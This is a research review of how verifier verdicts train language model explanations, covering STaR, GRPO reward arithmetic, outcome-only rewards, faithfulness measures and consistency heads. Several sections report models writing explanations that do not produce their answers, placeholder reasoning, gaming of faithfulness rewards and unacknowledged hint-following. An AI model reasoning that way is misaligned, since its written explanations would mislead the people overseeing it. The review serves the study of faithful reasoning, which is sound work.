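# Training a model's explanations with an external verifier of its claims

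## Claims, explanations and verifiers: how a verdict becomes a training signal

A language model that answers a question can usually write out reasons for its answer. For some questions, an external procedure can check the answer. A proof checker can test a proof, a Go engine can evaluate a position, and a short program can compare a number with an answer key. Developers train models on such verdicts, mostly through reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In *What is RLVR?*, Kyars includes test results, formal proofs and other checkable outcomes among the method's reward signals. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors in *Checking the Checkers* and write that most open reasoning models now rely on the method. The verdict normally concerns only the answer. Using it to improve the reasons as well is harder, because a right answer can come with bad reasons.

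Selection sort repeatedly finds the smallest remaining element of a list and swaps it into place, so its running time grows with the square of the list's length n, written O(n²). In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) gave selection sort code to a small language model, which wrote a short explanation and claimed a running time of O(n²). The claim matched the answer computed by a program, but the explanation described a different algorithm. It began "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and went on to give a running time of O(n). Ananthula and Kumarappan had made this failure more likely by deliberately pairing code with mismatched explanations in the training data. Even so, the program could not detect the mismatch, because it checked only the claim.

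### Five objects and three questions

Five objects recur throughout this field. The input x is the problem or position. The explanation e is the text the model gives to support its claim, which some papers call a rationale, a reasoning chain or a trace. The claim c is a statement that can be judged right or wrong, such as an answer, a win rate or a stated fact. The verifier V is any procedure outside the trained model that judges the claim, and the verdict v is its output, usually 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". Ananthula and Kumarappan put a marker token before each of the input, the explanation and the claim, so that software can find the claim without interpreting the surrounding prose.

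People who rely on a verdict may want it to answer any of three questions:

- Is the claim true?
- Does the explanation support the claim, so that a reader who accepts the one has reason to accept the other?
- Did the explanation produce the claim, or did the network compute the claim by some other route?

A claim can pass the verifier even when its explanation doesn't support it. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes examples of bad explanations that a model wrote for correct answers to commonsense questions. One question asked where a man was likely to be if he was drinking coffee while waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, then concluded that the answer was the train station, which matched the answer key. The claim therefore passes, although the explanation supports the airport and can hardly have produced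 the claim. Zelikman and colleagues attribute the error to hints that contained the correct answer, which the model had apparently learned to repeat regardless of what it had just written.

The opposite case is harder to spot. A model might pick up the answer from a function's name, then give a textbook account of why selection sort takes O(n²) steps. The claim is true and the explanation supports it, but the explanation did not influence the claim. Readers cannot detect this from the text, so researchers have to intervene, for instance by replacing the network's internal state at the explanation and checking whether the claim changes.

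Most verifiers check only whether the claim is true, sometimes by design. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses a language model as a judge and shows it the question, the reference answer and the predicted answer, but withholds the reasoning to avoid biasing it. This is sensible for grading answers, but it means the reasoning can affect the verdict only through the answer it leads to.

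### What each kind of verifier certifies

A programmatic verifier computes its verdict by fixed rules, while a learned verifier is a trained model and can be wrong in systematic ways. The meaning of an acceptance varies considerably within each group.

| Verifier | What an acceptance certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | The answer matches a reference under the coded rules | Whether the reference is right |
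| Proof checker, such as Lean | The proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the statement captures the intended problem |
| Test suite | The program passes these tests | How the program behaves on other inputs |
| Game engine, such as KataGo for Go | The claim agrees with the engine's estimate | Whether the engine has judged the position correctly |
| Evidence label | The claim agrees with a stored label, such as "supports" or "refutes" | Whether the model used the evidence |
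| Learned judge | Another model accepts the claim | Whatever that model gets wrong |
| Probe on the model's internals | A simple classifier can read the information there | Whether the model uses or states it |

The gaps in the right-hand column matter in practice. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests of one programming benchmark accept 15.3% of a model's programs that a larger test suite rejects, though inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong. Formal proof has a similar weakness in the statement to be proved, before any proof is checked. An audit of five benchmarks found thousands of problems, including formal statements that were vacuous and others that nobody could prove.

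If an explanation is itself a formal proof, a proof checker tests every step, so unlike the other programmatic verifiers it checks whether the explanation supports the claim as well as whether the claim is true. It does not check ordinary prose, so Lean will accept a valid proof even if the model attaches a muddled paragraph to it.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A verifier can err by passing a wrong claim, which is a false acceptance, or by failing a right one, which is a false rejection. Let α be the share of wrong claims that it accepts and β the share of right claims that it rejects. A wrong claim then earns an average verdict of α, and a right claim earns 1 − β. The difference between them is

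J = 1 − α − β.

J measures how well the verdict separates right claims from wrong ones. A perfect verifier has J = 1. At J = 0 the verdict is no better than a coin toss, and below zero, training favours wrong claims. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker had 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances, while a language model used as a judge had 16.2% false rejections and 33.6% false acceptances. If these figures are rates in the sense above, J is about 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the judge.

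The formula assumes that the verifier's errors depend only on whether the claim is right. If they depend on wording or format, a model can learn to trigger them, and J then understates the danger.

Rule-based checkers tend to err by rejecting correct answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used ones on mathematics answers. Over 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on a harder dataset. Typical misses include equivalent answers such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". The checkers also rejected a larger share of correct answers when the models being tested were stronger. Adding a learned verifier as a second check recovered some of these answers, but learned verifiers are easier to fool during training.

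Whether a verdict counts as an error depends on what the designer wanted from it. Gupta and Joshi note that if the aim is valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false acceptance. By that standard, the selection sort verdict was a mistake, even though the program computed the running time correctly.

### Hidden states, heads and probes

Some methods use the verdict inside the network, and describing them requires a few terms. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network computes a series of intermediate vectors called hidden states. A head is a small output layer that turns hidden states into a prediction. Every language model has a head that predicts the next token, and researchers can add others. A claim head predicts a structured claim, such as a win-rate bracket. A consistency head predicts the verifier's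 label from the hidden states of the explanation alone.

Such heads can be very small. In Ananthula and Kumarappan's Go experiments, the consistency head averages the 256-number hidden states over the explanation, then applies one linear layer with ten outputs, one per win-rate bracket. The layer has 2,560 weights and ten offsets.

A probe may have the same form as a head trained with the network, but it is used for measurement. Researchers fit a probe to a trained network and leave the network unchanged, whereas training a head together with the network also changes the hidden states the head reads. If a probe succeeds, the information can be decoded from the hidden states, but the network may not use it. A probe with enough capacity can also score well by learning the task itself.

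### Origins, 2021–2022

Two early papers established much of this pattern. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each of several thousand school maths problems and labelled each solution by its final answer alone. They used these labels to train a verifier, a language model with a scalar head of two extra parameters that estimated after each token whether the solution would turn out right. At test time, the verifier ranked 100 new solutions to each problem and returned the best. With the verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that flawed reasoning would be labelled correct if it reached the right answer. They also found that accuracy fell when the verifier had more than about 400 solutions to choose from, probably because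 the extra solutions included wrong ones that it scored highly. They used the verifier only to select among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. A year later, Zelikman and colleagues trained a model on those of its own explanations that had led to right answers.

### Three paths from the verdict to the model

STaR is the simplest method for turning verdicts into a training signal. The model writes an explanation and an answer for each question. The training program keeps only the samples with correct answers, fine-tunes the original model on them, and repeats the process. Zelikman and colleagues show that this approximates a reinforcement learning update in which each sample's contribution is multiplied by its verdict. A rejected sample has a verdict of zero, so the model learns nothing from questions it always fails.

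To address this, they gave the model the right answer as a hint, asked for an explanation that leads to it, and then deleted the hint from the training example. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, this raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. The same model reached 60.0% when trained to answer directly. But the hints teach the model to write explanations for answers it already has, which is a drawback for anyone who cares how the model arrived at its claim.

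Some evidence suggests that filtering improved the explanations too. Twenty crowdworkers ranked explanations for questions that the model had answered correctly both with and without this training, and they were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's explanation higher. The test was small, and Zelikman and colleagues call it preliminary. The crowdworkers also preferred the model's explanations to human-written ones, many of which were very poor.

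The developer can also use the verifier's label to train the model through its hidden states. This method adds a weighted penalty to the ordinary next-token loss for each wrong prediction by the consistency head. Training to reduce this total pushes the network to encode the label in the hidden states of the explanation. The penalty scores only those hidden states, so the explanation's words are still scored by the next-token loss alone.

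Reinforcement learning, the most common way to turn a verdict into a training signal, scores the text the model emits. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization, which samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's score with the group average. Unlike simple filtering, it makes below-average answers less likely as well as making above-average answers more likely.

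### The reward arithmetic

Suppose that a model answers the selection sort question four times, and that a program checks only the stated running time.

| Explanation | Claim | Verdict | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two nested loops over the list | O(n²) | 1 | +1 |
| Adds up a list in one pass | O(n²) | 1 | +1 |
| Two nested loops over the list | O(n) | 0 | −1 |
| Halves the list at every step | O(n log n) | 0 | −1 |

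The mean of the four verdicts is 0.5. Subtracting it leaves +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5, and dividing by it gives the advantages, which are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes sampled text with a positive advantage more probable and text with a negative advantage less probable.

Every token of an answer gets the same advantage, as *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) also notes. The words "adds up a list in one pass" therefore get the same push as "two nested loops" in the first row, apart from an adjustment for the length of the answer. In the third row, training makes a sound description of the code less likely because a wrong claim follows it.

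The size of the push depends on q, the share of answers in the group that are right. A right answer gets an advantage of √((1 − q)/q) and a wrong one gets −√(q/(1 − q)). With one right answer in four, the right one gets about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. So on hard questions, where right answers are rare, a lucky guess with a nonsensical explanation gets an especially strong push. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Some later versions skip the division by the standard deviation, which weakens the extra push for rare right answers, but they still give every token in an answer the same advantage.

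*DeepSeekMath* also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps. A learned model scored each step, and each token was credited for the steps that ended at or after it. This worked better than scoring whole answers, but it requires a verifier that can judge steps.

A verdict on the final claim alone can still improve explanations, but only indirectly. Suppose sound explanations lead to a correct claim with probability a, and unsound ones with probability b. Averaged over many samples, the reward favours sound explanations in proportion to a − b. In long addition, b is close to zero because a wrong intermediate step nearly always makes the sum wrong. In a five-way multiple-choice question, guessing alone makes b about 0.2, and Zelikman and colleagues estimate it at nearer 0.3 for simple word-association tricks. For a yes-or-no claim, b is about 0.5. If the network computes its claim without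 using the explanation, a equals b, and the reward does not favour sound explanations, however accurate the verifier is.

Zelikman and colleagues saw a related problem when they sampled more randomly to collect more right answers. More of those answers came from incorrect reasoning. After the model trained on them, its written working for addition problems gradually became meaningless and its progress stalled.

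## Rewarding only the final answer: what happens to the explanation

An outcome-only reward depends on the final answer and not on the explanation. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested on 40 tasks whether training with this reward improves the explanation anyway. Training raised accuracy, but on many tasks the explanations became vaguer or had less influence on the answer. These results count against the common assumption that explanations will improve because a model that reasons better should also answer better.

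### Two measures of an explanation

Yu and colleagues needed a number for whether the explanation produced the claim, and another for whether it supports the claim.

They call the first causal importance. The test cuts the explanation short, makes the model answer at once, and records how probable the original claim still is. Let T be the number of tokens in the explanation, and let p(k) be the probability of the claim once the model has the problem and the first k tokens. If p(k) already equals p(T) when k is small, the rest of the text made no difference. To compare two such probabilities, the test treats each as the bias of a coin and takes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the coins:

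JS(p, r) = H((p + r)/2) − (H(p) + H(r))/2

Here H is the entropy of a coin with the given bias. With logarithms to base 2, JS is 0 for identical coins and 1 for opposite certainties. Causal importance is the average over all the cutting points:

CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(p(k), p(T)), summed over k = 1, …, T

In an invented example with four cutting points, if the probability of the final answer goes 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 as the explanation unfolds, causal importance is about 0.34. If the probability is 0.9 throughout, causal importance is zero, because the answer was settled before the explanation began. If it goes 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, the score is only 0.13, even though the model may have derived the answer early in the explanation and then checked it. So a low score can mean either that the answer didn't depend on the explanation or that the model derived it early in the text. *Mechanistic Evidence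 for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges the same ambiguity in a related test, where a step may have little effect because the earlier steps were already enough.

The other measure, sufficiency, uses a separate reader model, GPT-4o-mini. A program first deletes the answer wherever it appears in the explanation e, which leaves e′. The reader then follows e′ to an answer twice, once with the question x and once without it:

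SR = 1 if reader(x, e′) = reader(e′), and 0 otherwise

An explanation is sufficient if a reader can reach the answer from it without seeing the question, an idea that comes from earlier work on training explanations for a weaker reader. One model solved 91a + 101 = 2103 by subtracting 101 to get 2002 and dividing by 91. This explanation is sufficient because a reader can get 22 from those steps alone. For a futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs between the cells, the model wrote only that the player needs to find the correct numbers, so a reader who can't see the puzzle can't work out the answer.

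Neither measure checks whether the explanation is correct. Sufficiency compares the reader's two answers with each other, so a clear but wrong derivation can pass. Yu and colleagues also call the measure permissive because a capable reader can fill in missing steps. They treat a low score as good evidence that an explanation is vague, but a high score as much weaker evidence that it is complete. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1-mini as the reader hardly changed the results, though two models from the same developer may well fill the same gaps.

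### Forty puzzle tasks

The tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of programs that generate puzzles and grade the answers by rule. Yu and colleagues mostly chose tasks on which the starting model sometimes succeeded, and preferred tasks with many possible answers over yes-or-no questions. For each task they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 examples. They used group relative policy optimization, with eight responses per question and up to 1,024 tokens of explanation.

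Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. At the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Tasks that started low tended to stay low, with a rank correlation between starting and final values of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. A developer therefore cannot count on outcome-only reward to improve explanations. The results don't show that it generally damages them either, since each measure held steady or rose on more than half of the tasks.

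The low-scoring explanations contain little or no reasoning. For a small sudoku, the trained model wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers from the rules, but deduced none. Yu and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B on the same tasks as a check, and it came to explain its futoshiki answers with the words "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its prompt. Low scores were even more common with Qwen2.5-1.5B. With the 7-billion-parameter version, sufficiency generally rose, but causal importance stayed near zero on some tasks.

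Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of tasks with smaller gains. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, accuracy rose by slightly less than 50 points, from 0.11 to 0.56, but causal importance still rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

But higher scores do not guarantee sound reasoning. In one sample from MATH, the task is to find the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. The trained model's explanation instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), which has a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, so its area also happens to be 4.5. The response earns the full outcome reward, and a reader following its arithmetic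 would probably reach 4.5 whether or not they had seen the question.

### Learning the task without the explanation

Yu and colleagues suspected that their models could learn many of these tasks without using the explanation. To test this, they trained a second set of models the same way, but with a prompt that required an immediate answer. On tasks where the explaining model finished below 0.15 on both measures, its accuracy was on average 0.053 lower than the direct-answer model's. On tasks where it finished high on either measure, its accuracy was 0.18 higher.

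Training a model to answer directly and truncating its explanations identify much the same tasks as ones where the explanation contributes nothing. The direct-answer result is the most persuasive in the study, because cutting a text mid-sentence puts the model in an unnatural situation that might itself cause a strange score. The result also accounts for the vague explanations, because a reward on the answer cannot favour sound explanations that the model does not use.

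### Starting from a few expert explanations

Another possible cause is that a small model may never write a useful explanation of, say, a matrix puzzle, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen text that the model already sometimes produces. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and asked o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, to write solutions as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the explanations alone, without the final answers, and then ran the usual outcome-only training.

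| Expert explanations | Causal importance at the end | Sufficiency at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Even two examples kept sufficiency from collapsing. Accuracy also rose, from a plateau of about 0.3 without expert explanations to between 0.5 and 0.63 with the larger sets.

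The model could reach an accuracy of 0.3 without a useful explanation, but it did considerably better once it had learned to write out the steps, which outcome-only training had failed to teach it. This complicates the claim that these tasks do not need an explanation. Some of the gain may have come from task knowledge in the expert texts, since worked solutions normally reach the answer even without a final answer line. However, there were only 512 worked solutions, compared with the 20,000 graded examples that every model received.

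### Adding the measures to the reward

Expert explanations are not always available, so Yu and colleagues also tried adding one of the measures to the reward:

reward = outcome score + weight × (sufficiency or causal importance)

To save computation, they cut the explanation at ten points instead of at every token. A weight of 1 worked best. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other, and final accuracy stayed close to that of outcome-only training. The accuracy result is a little surprising, because at a weight of 1 a wrong answer with a sufficient explanation earns as much as a right answer with an insufficient one. The added rewards did not reliably help on tasks where the starting model almost never succeeded.

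A model could exploit the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its explanation. The reader would then see the question both times, so its two answers would agree even if the explanation contained no reasoning. To test this, Yu and colleagues built a stricter measure that removes paraphrases of the question as well as the answer. They used it only to evaluate models trained with the ordinary rewards. Scores on this measure also rose, so copying cannot account for the whole gain. In the equation example, a reader could still get 22 from "2002 divided by 91" after the restated equation was removed.

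The stricter measure does not test whether the added steps make sense, and in some of the published samples they don't. One task asks how many swaps would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. A model trained with the causal importance reward filled two lists with arbitrary three-digit numbers and answered 557. A model trained with the sufficiency reward counted ten swaps for each of two patterns, then answered −1 on the grounds that both needed the same number. Other samples are much better and show real intermediate results for matrix operations. Yu and colleagues also had a language model check for concrete steps and explicit calculations. Both became more common, but the two lists of arbitrary numbers might well pass that check.

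Another weakness of causal importance as a reward is that a model can raise its score by leaving information out, because the score is high when the answer stays improbable until the end. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026; a different Yu) found that this happened with Gemma-3-4B. With the causal importance reward, the model's explanations averaged 316 tokens, and a language model judged 31% of the steps informative. With outcome-only reward, the figures were 1,890 tokens and 52%.

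The same study tested whether explanations state what influenced the answer. The test adds a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours it. It then counts how often the explanation acknowledges the hint when the model switches from a correct answer to the hinted one.

| Training of Gemma-3-4B | Accuracy on unseen tasks | Hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 20.2% |
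| Outcome-only reward | 41.8% | 18.8% |
| Outcome plus causal importance | 34.2% | 10.7% |
| Outcome plus sufficiency | 43.8% | 13.3% |
| Outcome plus step order (*CRoS*) | 46.8% | 34.0% |

This conflicts with the earlier finding that either measure improves explanations without reducing accuracy. Unlike the earlier experiments, the *CRoS* experiments trained on only two kinds of puzzle, tested on others, gave the added reward only to correct answers, and used a much weaker reader for sufficiency. The choice of training puzzles clearly matters. When the model trained on just one of the two kinds, the causal importance reward beat outcome-only reward on unseen tasks, 43.4% to 39.2%. For now, the safest conclusion is that rewarding causal importance can work but is fragile.

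The alternative in the last row of the table shuffles the lines of the explanation instead of cutting it. If ℓ(e) is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens given the problem and the explanation, the score is

F = ℓ(e) − average of ℓ over shuffled versions of e

Shuffling keeps every line, so a model gains nothing by writing less. However, the program computes ℓ with a frozen copy of the model from before training, so the score measures whether the order of the steps matters to that copy. The trained model may use the steps differently. An explanation made of independent facts would also score low, however much the model relied on it. The reward also had side effects. The trained model followed misleading hints more often than any other model in the comparison, and it was worse at declining unanswerable questions than the model trained on outcomes alone.

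### Larger models and harder tasks

These training experiments all used small models, mostly on puzzles. Several 2026 studies of larger models support the idea that a model can do without its explanation when the task is easy for it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. They cut explanations short and asked the model for its answer, fitted probes to the hidden states, and had another language model guess the answer from the text so far.

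On MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test that relies mainly on recall, the probes and the forced answers could predict the final answer almost from the start, long before the language model reading the text could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer became predictable gradually, at about the same pace from the probes as from the text. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, the largest model reached its MMLU answers earliest. The problem may therefore become more common as models grow, because a stronger model can answer more questions without working them out in writing.

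Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning models often move to a stable answer in a single step, well before the explanation ends. Stopping there shortened explanations by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. Truncation is hard to interpret in this case because the text before that step may have been essential.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step of Gemma-2-9B's explanation so that it was wrong, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. The model then reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. A low figure does not prove that the model ignored its explanation, because it may have read the wrong step and corrected it. But the higher figures on harder tasks are consistent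 with the results for DeepSeek-R1, and suggest that the puzzle results apply mainly to tasks a model can do without writing anything down.

Evidence on the effect of reinforcement learning itself is more mixed. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted flawed reasoning at the start of a model's response and counted the response as faithful if the insertion changed the model's reasoning or answer and the whole remained coherent. In two families of 7-billion-parameter models, adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the share of faithful responses, from 60% to 46% in MiMo and from 61% to 51% in Olmo 3. Reinforcement learning made almost no difference when applied to MiMo without the fine-tuning. The definition also penalizes recovery from errors, since a model that rejects the flaw and keeps its original view counts as unfaithful.

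Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested how well another model could detect the influence of a hint by reading the explanation. With outcome-only reward, detection improved during the first 300 training steps and then largely stalled, and the size of the gain depended heavily on the training data. But in the checkpoints where detection worked best, the model tended to attend less to the explanation and more to the question when producing its answer. So outcome-only reward may make an explanation more informative without making the answer depend on it. Unlike Qwen2.5-3B, both models in this study had learned from long written explanations before reinforcement learning began.

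The clearest disagreement comes from Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, who removed one sentence at a time from the explanations of 16 models. OpenAI's o4-mini changed its answer in 74–88% of these tests on five of six tasks, while most general-purpose models rarely did. Basu and Chakraborty credit reinforcement learning for the difference, but their conclusion deserves little weight because they had to guess how some of the models were trained. They classed Grok-4's reasoning mode as lacking such training partly because it scored low, so the argument is circular. On school maths, Nemotron-Ultra, also classed as lacking it, reached 89%, about the same as o4-mini. The highest scores on that task, 91% and 93%, came from two smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek made these by fine-tuning existing models on R1's written output, without further reinforcement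 learning, so training on expert explanations could account for their scores at least as well.

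## Heads on hidden states: verifier-coupled reasoning

Outcome-only reward uses the verdict to make a whole response more or less probable, without singling out the explanation. Ananthula and Kumarappan tried a more direct method, verifier-coupled reasoning, which trains the network together with a consistency head. In most settings the head learned to predict the verifier's label well from the explanation's hidden states, often perfectly. The written explanations did not improve, and several of the comparisons behind the head's high scores are weaker than they appear.

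### Three losses and the weights they change

Every training sequence contains a context x, an explanation e and a claim c. In advance, the verifier computes the correct label y = V(x), such as Lean's verdict on a proof or KataGo's win-rate bracket for a Go position. The label depends only on x, so the verifier never checks the model's own claims. During training, the explanations also come from the dataset, so the network processes text it did not write.

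Let h₁, …, hₙ be the hidden states of the n explanation tokens. Mean pooling averages them, and the consistency head turns the average into a probability for each label:

z = (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n

p = softmax(Wz + b)

Here W and b are the head's weights and offsets, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The full loss is

L = L_LM + λ_claim · L_claim + λ_cons · L_cons

L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss. L_claim penalises errors in the claim, for instance in a head that predicts the win rate as a number. Only some of the experiments include it. L_cons is −log p(y), which is large when the head gives the correct label a low probability. The two λ weights set how much L_claim and L_cons count.

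| Loss | Where it applies | Weights its gradient reaches |
|---|---|---|
| L_LM | Every token | Shared layers and next-token head |
| L_claim | The claim | Shared layers and claim head |
| L_cons | The average over the explanation | Shared layers and consistency head |

Because all three losses change the shared layers, the consistency loss can alter the text as a side effect. But no part of it compares the words with the label. Its gradient at explanation token i is

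∂L_cons/∂hᵢ = Wᵀ(p − y)/n

where y now stands for a vector with a 1 at the correct label and 0 elsewhere. The right-hand side is the same for every token. As with outcome-only reward, a nonsensical phrase gets the same push as a sound one.

The consistency loss also leaves out the step that produces the claim. In these models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones, and the claim comes after the explanation. Training can therefore make the label readable from the explanation's hidden states without teaching the network to use it when writing the claim.

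### Hiding the input from the claim

A model can also draw on the question directly when it writes its claim. Basu and Chakraborty measured attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier tokens, at the final answer token. On average, 71% went to the question and 29% to the explanation. This shows that the model can bypass the explanation, though attention shares don't show what determined the answer.

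Ananthula and Kumarappan propose an attention mask to close it. Explanation tokens can attend to the context and earlier explanation tokens. Claim tokens can attend only to a window of explanation tokens, not to the context or other claims. Ananthula and Kumarappan say this makes it impossible for the claim to bypass the explanation.

That is true of the explanation's hidden states but not of its words. While the network processes the words "computes the sum of a list", it can still attend to the selection sort code and store O(n²) in the hidden states over those words. The claim tokens can then get O(n²) from those states, although a human reader could not get it from the words.

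Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit for a similar mask in *CASE*. They prove that the mask removes the direct path from question to answer, but note that it does not remove any information about the question already in the explanation's hidden states.

The mask still has a large effect. Wang and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, without further training, and tested the model on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Changing the question while keeping the explanation altered 35.8% of answers without the mask and 1.8% with it. Replacing the explanation with dots altered 4.2% of answers without the mask and 61.0% with it, though this is partly automatic, because a model that can see neither the question nor the explanation sees little besides the answer options. With the mask, accuracy rose from 92.2% to 93.4% on ARC-Easy and fell from 86.2% to 84.4% on a harder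 set of questions.

A stricter method deletes the question and recomputes the hidden states from the explanation's words alone. Wang and colleagues tried this on a version of the model they had also trained to rely on its explanations. It scored 93.8% on ARC-Easy, compared with 94.4% with the mask, so the words contained nearly everything the model needed for these easy questions. Changing the question still altered 20% of answers, even though the model no longer had access to it. Random sampling or changes to the answer options may explain this, and either would add noise to the other scores too.

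Ananthula and Kumarappan used their mask in larger Go experiments but don't compare results with and without it in those experiments. In a code experiment, a similar mask left the consistency head's accuracy at 100%, while the accuracy of the emitted claims fell from 100% to 80%.

### A ladder of tests

A readable label is weak evidence of a faithful explanation, so Ananthula and Kumarappan arranged their tests as a ladder, from easy to demanding.

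| Test | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Score the emitted claim | The claim is right | The explanation may be an afterthought |
| Score the consistency head | A linear layer can read the label | The network may not use the label |
| Swap in another explanation | The head responds to the explanation | The head may recognise stock phrases |
| Patch the explanation's hidden states | The states influence the claim | The influence may come from the input, not the words |
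| Read the generated text | The prose and the claim describe the same thing | The prose may not have produced the claim |

Patching means saving hidden states from one run and inserting them into another. It is the only test here that directly intervenes on the network's computation. The final test requires a human reader or a comparison with a reference text, and the code model failed it.

### Five settings and their controls

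The experiments used GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, or smaller networks trained from scratch, with no reinforcement learning.

| Setting | Measure | With consistency loss | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Claim follows patched states | 73–89% | 31% |
| Lean proofs | Head predicts Lean's verdict | 100% | 49–51% |
| Go positions | Head predicts win-rate bracket | 81.1% | 25.1% |
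| Code | Head accuracy over 12 claims | 98.6% | 28.6% |
| FEVER fact checking, from scratch | Head follows swapped evidence | 39% | 34% |

In the Lean and Go controls (right-hand column), the consistency head received no gradient, so it kept its random starting weights. A low score from such a head is weak evidence that the network lacks the information. In the Go data, about 56% of positions fall in the two extreme brackets, so always guessing the more common of the two would score at least 28%, which is better than the control's 25.1%. In the code setting, a head trained on random labels scored 56.2%, about twice the control's 28.6%, probably because it had learned which labels are common.

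A fairer control would take the network trained without the consistency loss, freeze it, and fit a new linear probe to its explanation states. Ordinary training can leave answers readable by such a probe. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) fitted a linear probe to trials on which a model had chosen the wrong answer, and the probe found the right one 73.9% of the time.

The choice of control also affects Ananthula and Kumarappan's finding that the loss helps detailed claims most. Accuracy on the class of algorithm rose from 13.4% to 99.0%, while accuracy on whether the code changes its input rose only from 77.4% to 98.8%. But the first question has seven possible answers and the second has two, so an untrained head would tend to do better on the second anyway.

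#### Synthetic sequences

Each synthetic example has one of eight underlying states, which determines both the explanation and the claim. For the patching test, Ananthula and Kumarappan ran a two-layer network on example A and saved its hidden states over the explanation after the first layer. They then ran it on example B with those hidden states inserted. With the explanation-only head, the network gave A's claim in 57 of 64 cases, compared with 20 for the control.

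This is the best evidence in the study that the loss can change how a network arrives at its claim. The sample is small, but the difference is well outside sampling error. But the saved states may already have contained information from A's input as well as its explanation, and the controls varied widely between runs. The control's claims never followed a swapped explanation in a longer run, but always did in a run with more overlap in vocabulary.

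Two other checks are uninformative. Patching after the second layer, which is the last, changed no claims in any model because no later layer remained to carry the information to the claim. Scoring the heads against randomly reassigned labels gave about one in eight correct, but any head would get that score, including one that had memorised the templates.

#### Lean proofs

Each Lean example contains a theorem, a proposed proof and a sentence about the proof, and the claim is whether Lean accepts the proof. Ananthula and Kumarappan trained GPT-2 on 1,000 examples and then swapped the sentences so that sentence and proof disagreed. For example, they paired a valid proof of "p and q" with a sentence about a faulty proof that established only p. The explanation-only head then predicted that Lean would reject the valid proof. Over 200 such swaps, this head's predictions matched the sentence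 every time and the proof's true status 1% of the time, while a head that averaged over the proof did the reverse.

The separation is clean, but the task is easy. The sentences came from small pools of paraphrases, five for each of seven kinds of error and four for each type of theorem, and nearly all of them reveal the verdict. A head can score 100% by sorting a few dozen sentences into favorable and unfavorable, without any information about the proof.

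The network's own claims were much worse than the head's predictions.

| Training of GPT-2 | Head accuracy | Emitted claim accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No consistency loss | 51.0% | 52.5% |
| Head reads explanation | 100% | 64.0% |
| Head reads proof | 100% | 91.5% |
| Head reads whole sequence | 100% | 99.0% |
| Head trained on random labels | 41.0% | 77.5% |

With the explanation-only head, the verdict could be read perfectly from the hidden states, but the model stated it correctly only 64% of the time. Training the head on random labels produced more accurate claims, so much of the difference between these runs may be due to chance.

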